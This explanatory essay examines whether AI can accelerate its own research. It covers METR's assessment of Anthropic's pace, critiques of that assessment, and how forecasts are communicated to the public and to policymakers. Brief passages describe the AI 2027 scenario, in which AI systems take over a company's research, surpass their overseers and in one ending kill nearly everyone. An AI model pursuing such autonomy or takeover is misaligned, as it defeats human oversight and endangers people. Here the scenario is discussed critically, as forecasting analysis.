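Forecasts of human-level AI in 2027 or 2028 usually assume recursive self-improvement on top of the present trend. In this loop, better models do more of the research at AI companies, and the research produces better models. A weak version already exists, because engineers at these companies use AI agents for much of their coding. People disagree about whether the loop will only add to the progress that people and chips would bring anyway, or become strong enough to keep accelerating without more of either.

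### When the loop sustains itself

Economists and forecasters often reduce the question to one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency (also called algorithmic efficiency) doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it has. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers, it takes

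2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.4 months |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates with no new chips or staff. At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 14 months, which is impossible, so some limit it omits would have to stop the process first. When r is below 1, progress slows unless the company adds chips or people. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, put r at about 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a range that allows both acceleration and slowdown.

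A shortage of compute makes the loop harder to sustain, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so that research effort is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only 41%, or half a doubling, and r has to exceed 2 for the loop to sustain itself. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra labour achieves nothing once every chip is busy. Better software may loosen this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

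A feedback loop that can't sustain itself can still have a large effect. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes possible extra research that produces another k doublings. Those lead to k² more, then k³, and so on. If k is below 1, the total, including the first doubling, is 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.5, the loop doubles the long-run rate of software progress that would come from new chips and staff alone, and at k = 2/3 it triples that rate. A company could therefore find that AI had doubled its pace even though the loop was too weak to keep going without more chips and staff.

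### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on AI speeding up AI research at any company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. A small METR team worked there from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys and its spending on running agents. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

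METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread with redrawn versions of METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

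METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, it guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI, but it thought other causes had mattered a great deal when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast.

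Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR had not expected a large acceleration, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Most of those who worked on the project came to accept that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though the team still disagreed at the end.

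### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, as Lorica reports. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

The result also relies on few models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them are unreleased and finished training between July and October. Dprkay thinks the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, caused a substantial jump, followed by a moderate acceleration. A jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the chart quite well. This reading leaves less for AI assistance to explain, and a company can't count on a jump from a new size of model every year. Dprkay accepts that METR's evidence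 rules out a jump with no change in slope afterwards.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in a November 2026 response to METR, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may just have caught up with OpenAI in the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. When Epoch's index sped up in 2024, the faster growth came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's did not speed up at all. Anthropic's progress sped up about a year later, by a similar factor of two, which is visible even in the public data. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

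The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Anthropic had been selling a reasoning model since February 2025, eight months before the bend. But OpenAI's experience supports the objection. Its researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet in November the company reported only a small rise in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. If agents doubled the pace at Anthropic, they should have made a clear difference at OpenAI too. Anthropic's agents may be better, or OpenAI may have needed AI just to keep its old pace as research got harder, but outsiders can't check either explanation. This comparison is a stronger reason to doubt the 80% figure than any choice of trend line.

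If Anthropic was only catching up, its scores should now rise in a straight line at the new rate, but if AI is driving the acceleration, they should rise faster and faster as the models improve. METR gives three reasons why its estimate may be too low: there is evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, further automation could speed up research more, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

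### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. The published version omits METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, its reasons for believing that AI now causes most of the acceleration.

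Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and hand other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

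Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement and independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its own research and engineering. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Anthropic's staff also collected data for the assessment, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Even so, METR's conclusions were less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public statements.

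In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the same report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted by KSL).

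Such a small difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, sets a threshold that the company meets when progress runs at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

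### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up its researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, estimates how much.

If better algorithms and growth in training compute normally each contribute half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Because research also depends on experiments, her formula makes algorithmic progress rise with the square root of labour, so labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate for today to about ten times. This would mean that every researcher at Anthropic does ten days' work in one day.

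That figure may even be too low. In Epoch's central estimate, algorithms provide only about 40% of the growth in effective compute. They would then have to improve 3.5 times as fast, and labour would have to be worth about 12 times as much, even if new ideas did not get harder to find. At the low end of Epoch's range, where algorithms provide a quarter of the growth, the factors are 5 and 25. Anyone who finds such gains hard to believe has a reason to think the acceleration was smaller than METR estimated or had other causes.

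In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express. Cotra notes that this closely matches her own figure. But Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, a programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may still have to wait a week for an experiment.

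In the spring, METR (2026) had already criticised such surveys in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI was as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. The author thought this very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true. The agreement between the polls and Cotra's calculation therefore adds little support, since the polls are unreliable and the calculation assumes the doubling it might seem to confirm.

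### The case that the loop is too weak

In his September essay on self-improving AI, Naam used an economic model to estimate that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep progressing very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but not to explode. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam argues that OpenAI's data show agents automating only short pieces of research, that better AI yields less and less extra speed, that keeping up the pace requires exponentially more chips and money, and that no acceleration was visible yet.

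If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to k in the formula above, his estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. The loop would then add only 11% to 25% to the long-run rate of software progress. METR's guess implies a much larger effect at Anthropic. Both could be right if the present acceleration is temporary. When AI first takes over a large share of the work, research effort jumps and progress speeds up. As new ideas get harder to find, the pace falls back unless the effort keeps growing. Cotra also expects diminishing returns, and concludes that AI's help has to keep increasing to hold the new pace.

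Naam's claim that there was no acceleration has held up less well than the rest of his essay. He published the essay six weeks before METR's report, when outsiders had no data on Anthropic's newest internal models. OpenAI's figures still support him, but METR's evidence from Anthropic counts against applying his claim to the whole industry.

Garicano and Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated. But according to Noahpinion, they conclude that an intelligence explosion is less likely than many people think, based on their evidence of rising research costs and an economic model of AI speeding up AI research.

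Rising costs alone can't show that r is below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, the number had doubled about 20 times. An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, so r for chips was about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort brought about five doublings in the number of transistors. Effort in AI research is also hard to estimate from spending, because companies have bid up chip prices and researchers' pay. Garicano and Imas's finding is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but whether the loop sustains itself depends on how fast they diminish.

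### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel expects AI to master AI research as suddenly as it mastered mathematics, because both have checkable results. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By autumn 2026, he says, one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He credits thousands of rounds of practice for this speed. He adds that much of AI research consists of persistently trying many ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields, which models already do well.

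Patel expects research effort to increase enormously once models match the best researchers. He says today's AIs work at about ten times human speed and could also work nights and weekends, so each would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. A week has 168 hours, about four times a normal working week, so his estimate roughly follows from his assumptions.

A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but testing an idea for training frontier models may require training a large one. Researchers usually try ideas on small models first, and some improvements disappear at larger scale. Fifty times as many ideas would then mostly create a longer queue for the same chips. Under the square-root formula, 50 times the labour with no extra compute speeds up research about sevenfold. That would still be a huge change, but the formula may overstate the effect of extra labour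 when the increase is so large.

Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. In October OpenAI's agents completed only 29% of such tasks without help, though that rate could rise quickly. His comparison is a good reason not to treat today's success rates as a limit. It applies best to parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as making code faster, and less well to deciding which expensive experiment to run.

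### How forecasters reacted

METR's report brought the *AI 2027* team's forecast back to 2027, and Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

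Mowshowitz updated only slightly. He had already expected something like this, and thinks that people who were surprised had previously made a mistake. Someone who expected a speed-up of 1.2x should update much more on the same evidence than someone who expected 2x, so the size of the reaction to METR's report is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would not be enough to move a forecast from 2030 to 2027. Suppose a forecaster in November 2026 expected an AI system to reach some level in mid-2030 if progress continued at the old rate. At twice that rate, the date moves to about September 2028. At 1.4 times the old rate, which is METR's figure when other companies' models are included, it moves to mid-2029. A forecaster who had already allowed for some acceleration should move the date less. For the date to move to 2027, the pace would have to keep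 rising, and one company's results over a single year can't establish that it will.

Forecasters have good reason to move their dates earlier and to take a self-sustaining loop more seriously than they did in the summer. But the evidence does not justify treating 2027 as the expected date, because the public data fit a single acceleration about as well as a compounding one, and OpenAI's pace hardly changed. The catastrophe that Paul Christiano warned could happen within six months would require even faster change. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training Anthropic's models.

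## Explaining the trend to the public

Most people will never read a METR report, so advocates who want them to take the trend seriously use a single chart, a comparison with the first weeks of Covid, a story set in the near future, or demonstrations of what AI has recently become able to do. These advocates usually assume that people underestimate exponential growth and would be more concerned if they understood it. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate it, but there is much less experimental evidence that correcting them changes what they want done about AI.

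### One chart

METR's time-horizon chart has reached a much wider audience than most AI research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which carries a New York Times report, describes investors and researchers poring over the chart and AI companies competing for the highest score. Part of the chart's appeal is that its vertical axis uses hours of work, which everyone understands, whereas a point on Epoch's index means nothing to an outsider.

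The familiar unit also misleads people, and MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Many readers mistake the task length for the time an AI can work alone, and a 50% success rate for reliability. Even the New York Times reporter, who spent an afternoon at METR's office, wrote that the point was to learn how long agents could work before getting stuck, and described the tasks as ones an agent completes "reliably".

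Other people forget which tasks METR tested. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that people posting METR's chart on social media were making claims about tasks in general, which METR had not done. None of the people whose posts he saw considered that a graph of software tasks might not apply to other kinds of thinking.

Todd explains the chart to lay readers more carefully. He says that even getting a shelf put up means deciding where it goes, finding a contractor, agreeing a price and checking the result, and that AI is very bad at all of this. He argues that the graph suggests this is about to change, because models may soon complete tasks lasting several weeks. METR (2026) is more cautious and calls speculation about the effects of such long horizons "fraught", partly because its own tasks involve no teamwork.

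In a 2025 METR trial, AI slowed experienced developers down. According to The Indian Express, many sceptics cited the result as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype. METR later estimated that AI was probably making developers about 20% faster.

### The same figures on two axes

A communicator also has to choose the chart's vertical axis. The table below gives Lee's rounded figures for five models. Its last two columns show each point's height on a chart 120 millimetres tall, with an ordinary axis from zero to 12 hours or a logarithmic one from 30 seconds to 12 hours.

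| Model | Task length | Height, ordinary axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 0.7 mm | 34 mm |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 7 mm | 72 mm |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 30 mm | 97 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 120 mm | 120 mm |

On a linear axis, an exponential always looks almost flat and then steep at the end, no matter when you draw it. On such a chart of AI progress, three-quarters of the rise falls in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so AI seems to have done almost nothing for years and then exploded. A chart from December 2024, with o1 at the top, would have put GPT-4 at a tenth of o1's height, and AI would have seemed to be exploding then too.

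The logarithmic axis makes progress look steady and almost unremarkable. The last step is the smallest on the page, even though it added nine hours, compared with three and a half minutes for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Someone who doesn't notice the scale could easily conclude that progress is slowing.

An ordinary axis also gives the most visual weight to the least certain measurement. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, would be more than half a metre above the top of the chart on the ordinary axis, but 28 millimetres above it on the logarithmic one.

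In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans the same Covid death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Of those who saw the linear scale, 84% correctly answered a basic question about the graph, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic scale. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred. Semra Sevi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Canada that year and found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement. Readers find logarithmic charts harder to understand, but the two experiments gave different results on whether the scale changes which policies they support.

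### How people misjudge exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiments on this bias. In one task, participants saw an index of pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and had to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. On tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Participants still underestimated growth when they saw graphs, received special instructions about exponential growth, or had everyday experience of things that grow.

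Joris Lammers and colleagues had more success with instructions during the pandemic. In their three studies of Americans in late March 2020, participants thought of the virus's growth as roughly linear, conservatives more so than liberals. When the researchers told participants to avoid this mistake, their estimates of the virus's growth rose and so did their support for social distancing.

The best evidence for the advocates' approach comes from March 2020, when correcting people's mistake about how fast infections were growing changed what they wanted done. But everyone already understood that more infections meant more deaths, and distancing was an obvious response. Someone who learns that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months may not know what this means for their own life or which policy would help.

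In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski offers some aids to intuition about exponential growth. One is the rule of 72, by which something that grows x% a week doubles in about 72/x weeks. Another is that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. At one doubling every four months, that takes three years and four months. He also suggests writing predictions down, because people otherwise forget how poorly they foresaw what was coming.

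Advocates sometimes use the bias to explain why others disagree. FAI cites the Wharton paper's flattening curve as an amusing case of "exponential blindness". But Ge and colleagues understood exponentials and chose the wrong curve. The bias makes people miscalculate the results of a known growth rate, and has nothing to do with whether that rate will last. It may explain why a casual observer was surprised by 2026, but it is a poor reply to a critic who has a reason to expect a slowdown.

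### The comparison with February 2020

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made the best-known early comparison with Covid on 27 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he wrote that public commentators had failed to take the pandemic seriously long after anyone could extrapolate its timing and scale, and that talk of an AI bubble repeated the error. He also forecast that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 reached that length in February on METR's 50% measure, though most people would not picture a model that fails half of such tasks.

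The comparison reached a far larger audience through *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay by the head of the AI company OthersideAI. Shumer asks readers to remember when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, about three weeks before the entire world changed. He thinks AI is now at the same stage, when the warnings seem overblown.

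Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, put the essay's readership at over 70 million and said its analogy between AI and Covid "falls apart on contact" because AI, unlike a virus, has to pass through procurement, regulation, liability rules and office habits to spread. He added that the essay's evidence was almost entirely personal. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can now do long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, recalled that people in the technology industry already knew in February 2020 how quickly a virus could spread.

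The comparison also exaggerates the speed. In many countries, Covid cases doubled roughly every three days in March 2020, or about seven times in three weeks. At one doubling every four months, AI task lengths take 28 months to double seven times. That is fast for a technology, but it leaves people far more time to notice and respond.

The analogy's more serious weakness is that epidemiologists know how epidemics work. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that an epidemic can be forecast from how quickly it spreads, how likely patients are to be cured and how many people are susceptible. Nobody has equivalent figures for AI, so the analogy makes the AI forecast sound better founded than it is.

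The comparison with COVID-19 also relies on an epidemic that people remember because the early alarm was justified. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Ebola could cause up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. The whole epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases because governments, aid workers and local people changed what they were doing. The extrapolation was useful as a warning but very inaccurate as a prediction.

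These objections do not refute Schrittwieser's narrower point that public attention lags behind a growing quantity. METR's estimate for the best model more than tripled in the six months around his post.

### A story with dates

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, describes an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and soon surpass the people in charge. In one ending the company slows down in time, and in the other AI kills nearly everyone. A story like this can explain things that a line on a chart can't, such as why people who see the danger might carry on anyway.

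It can also make a sequence of events seem more probable than it is. If a story depends on ten developments, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. But each step seems likely when the reader reaches it, and people tend not to multiply the probabilities together.

At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some of the professionals there for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the second group gave a probability about three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

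Kokotajlo's team published the forecasts behind its scenario and did not claim that events would follow it. Because the scenario dates events by month, critics can check it against what happens, which they can't do with a vague warning. The team did this itself when it graded the scenario in February 2026. But many more people remember the year in the title than have read the research behind the scenario.

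Readers may also count the same evidence twice. Naam observes that other famous charts of an approaching takeoff often use METR's measure and data, and he places the original *AI 2027* forecast among them. Someone who is struck by METR's chart and then convinced by the *AI 2027* scenario therefore has less independent evidence than it seems.

### Before and after

Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School used his own One Useful Thing article, *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, as a demonstration. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences of suggestions, and within minutes it produced research, graphics and citations that would have taken him hours. It also found that he had miscounted the months since his previous book on AI.

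The charts compare AI in late 2026 with GPT-4. By his count, 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was when it came out, and 19 of them can run on a modern smartphone. The cost of one correct answer on a graduate-level science test fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750. Readers who haven't used AI since 2023 probably learn more from these comparisons than from a doubling time.

But Mollick chose a job that AI does well. He admits that AI is still quite bad at writing long texts. He also had it make many versions, picked some and sent others back, so the reader sees only the ones he chose. He writes that other studies suggest AI can now do 17 weeks of work or more. That is 680 working hours, about 17 times what METR found for GPT-6 Astra in November. The figure may hold for a few precisely specified jobs, but it doesn't describe ordinary work.

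People who try AI for themselves may not react as advocates expect. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain used generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology, but they still became more supportive of progressive social policies. The tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's agents, so a repeat of the experiment could give different results.

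### What the public already expects

Americans surveyed in 2018 expected powerful AI sooner than AI researchers surveyed two years earlier, although advocates tend to assume the public thinks it is far away. The median American respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person by 2028, whereas the researchers had put the 50% point about 45 years away. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates than other Americans, but still earlier ones than the experts.

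In 2023 the median American expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). These medians exclude people who answered "never". Respondents also expected "human-level AI" in five years, three years after AGI, though most researchers would call the two nearly the same thing. Many people were probably guessing at the meaning of unfamiliar terms.

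A Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), found that only 28% of respondents expected AGI to arrive at all. Just a quarter of those invited took part, and the researchers warn that the wording of such questions can substantially change the answers, as it does even with experts. All three surveys predate the AI agents of 2026.

The American answers had not produced a great deal of political pressure by the spring of 2026, so hearing that AGI might come soon is not enough to create it. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reported that Americans felt broadly negative about AI but did not rank it among their 20 most important issues, though in January it had been rising faster than any other issue.

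Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, but were widely pessimistic about the effects on jobs and wanted government to act. Even so, AI had not become a strongly polarising issue.

### Experiments with arrival dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when AI is predicted to replace workers sooner. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the date given as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth, a control group, read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own and other people's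 jobs, said how worried they were, and gave their views on policies.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) found that reading any of its three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change which policies they wanted. Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not raise concern about losing jobs more than later ones did, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or paid retraining.

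When each forecast was analysed separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found this forecast more credible. That is plausible, but the result may also be due to chance, because a significant effect in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ.

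With roughly 610 people per group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a sixth of a standard deviation, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. A short text is also a weak treatment compared with months of news, and in 2024 few people had seen an AI agent finish a piece of work. The experiment is still the best available test of the idea that telling people a nearer date will mobilise them, and its result was evidence against that idea.

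Some studies report much larger shifts, but with weaker designs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% at a public talk and discussion at Harvard. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. But people who go to such a talk are already interested, as the initial 50% suggests, and they may give the answer that seems expected just after hearing the speaker. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, but self-reports are a poor measure of whether a text has changed people's minds.

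The subject of a message about AI may matter more to the public than its forecast of how fast AI will progress. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists exponential growth bias among the barriers to public engagement with AI risk, and reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test compared themes, so it can't show whether a better explanation of exponential growth would have helped.

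### Who is making the claim

People also judge the speaker. In 2023 only 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, according to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*. A company that says its technology will soon transform the world is also giving investors a reason to buy its shares. As Infobae notes, METR's finding that Anthropic had almost doubled its pace came out while the company was preparing to list on the stock market, but also after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

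One common answer is to use an independent messenger, and METR is the obvious candidate. It takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that it has other ties to them. One co-author of the Anthropic assessment received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff to withdraw from a project in that situation. It also acknowledged in May that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These ties don't suggest that METR's findings are wrong, but they matter more because outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

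Zvi Mowshowitz instead points out that people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that AI was moving fast, and asks why anyone thought their private evidence showed otherwise. METR's report partly supports him, since the internal figures METR saw were higher than Anthropic's public ones. But people who only wanted to raise the share price would say the same. OpenAI's November data are more persuasive, because the company published a success rate below 50% and only a small rise in its pace, neither of which helps it sell shares.

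Dated predictions carry a further risk. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of this forecast, and called it the only official AGI forecast from an AI company that its author knew of. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis makes the forecast look less far-fetched for mathematics. But if the other predicted capabilities do not arrive by spring 2027, critics will be able to quote the forecast against every later one.

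Evidence from weather warnings suggests that false alarms can do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The effect may be weaker for AI, because AI forecasts come from many people who disagree, rather than repeatedly from one agency.

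Advocates reply that a forecast without a date can't be wrong and so is uninformative, and that a warning can be useful even if it comes a few years early. Both points are fair, but a range of dates with probabilities would satisfy them too. The argument for leading with the nearest date is that it influences people, but in Menon and Zhang's experiment a forecast date of 2026 influenced them no more than 2060 did.

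## Making the case to policymakers

Unlike members of the public, legislators and ministers have to decide how to respond to a forecast about AI before anyone knows whether it was right, because a law they start on today may not take effect for years. Advocates therefore make a more modest argument to them: progress has a substantial chance of continuing, which is enough to justify preparing now.

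In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, while AI will probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer".

Lawmaking has been slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI can do would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology think tank, addressed a US Senate forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in December 2023. AI regulation was still stalled in the Senate in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey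 Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

### When preparing is worth the cost

Suppose a government thinks AI will either keep improving at its recent rate for three years or stall. If progress continues and the country is unprepared, it will suffer $100 billion of damage, say from cyberattacks. Testing rules, incident reporting and better defences would cost $2 billion whatever happens and would prevent 30% of the damage.

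| Total cost | Progress continues | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | $72 billion | $2 billion |
| Do nothing | $100 billion | nothing |

If preparing costs 2 units and reduces the losses from continued progress from 100 units to 70, its expected cost is 2 + 70p, where p is the probability that progress continues. The expected cost of doing nothing is 100p, so preparing is cheaper whenever p is above 2/30, or about 7%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 20% and an enthusiast who puts it at 80% should therefore choose the same policy, and they don't have to settle their argument about METR's chart first.

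The other numbers in the example matter at least as much:

| Change to the example | Preparing now is cheaper if the chance of continued progress is above |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The government can still prepare later, at the same cost but with half the effect | 12% |
| Continued progress causes the damage in only one case in five | 33% |
| Preparation prevents 5% of the damage | 40% |
| Preparation costs $20 billion | 67% |

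Trend data only help estimate the probability that AI progress will continue. They don't show whether more capable AI would cause damage or whether a given law would prevent it. Cheap measures are justified under a wide range of assumptions. An expensive measure, such as halting development, is justified only if that probability is high, the damage would be very large, or there is good evidence that the measure would work.

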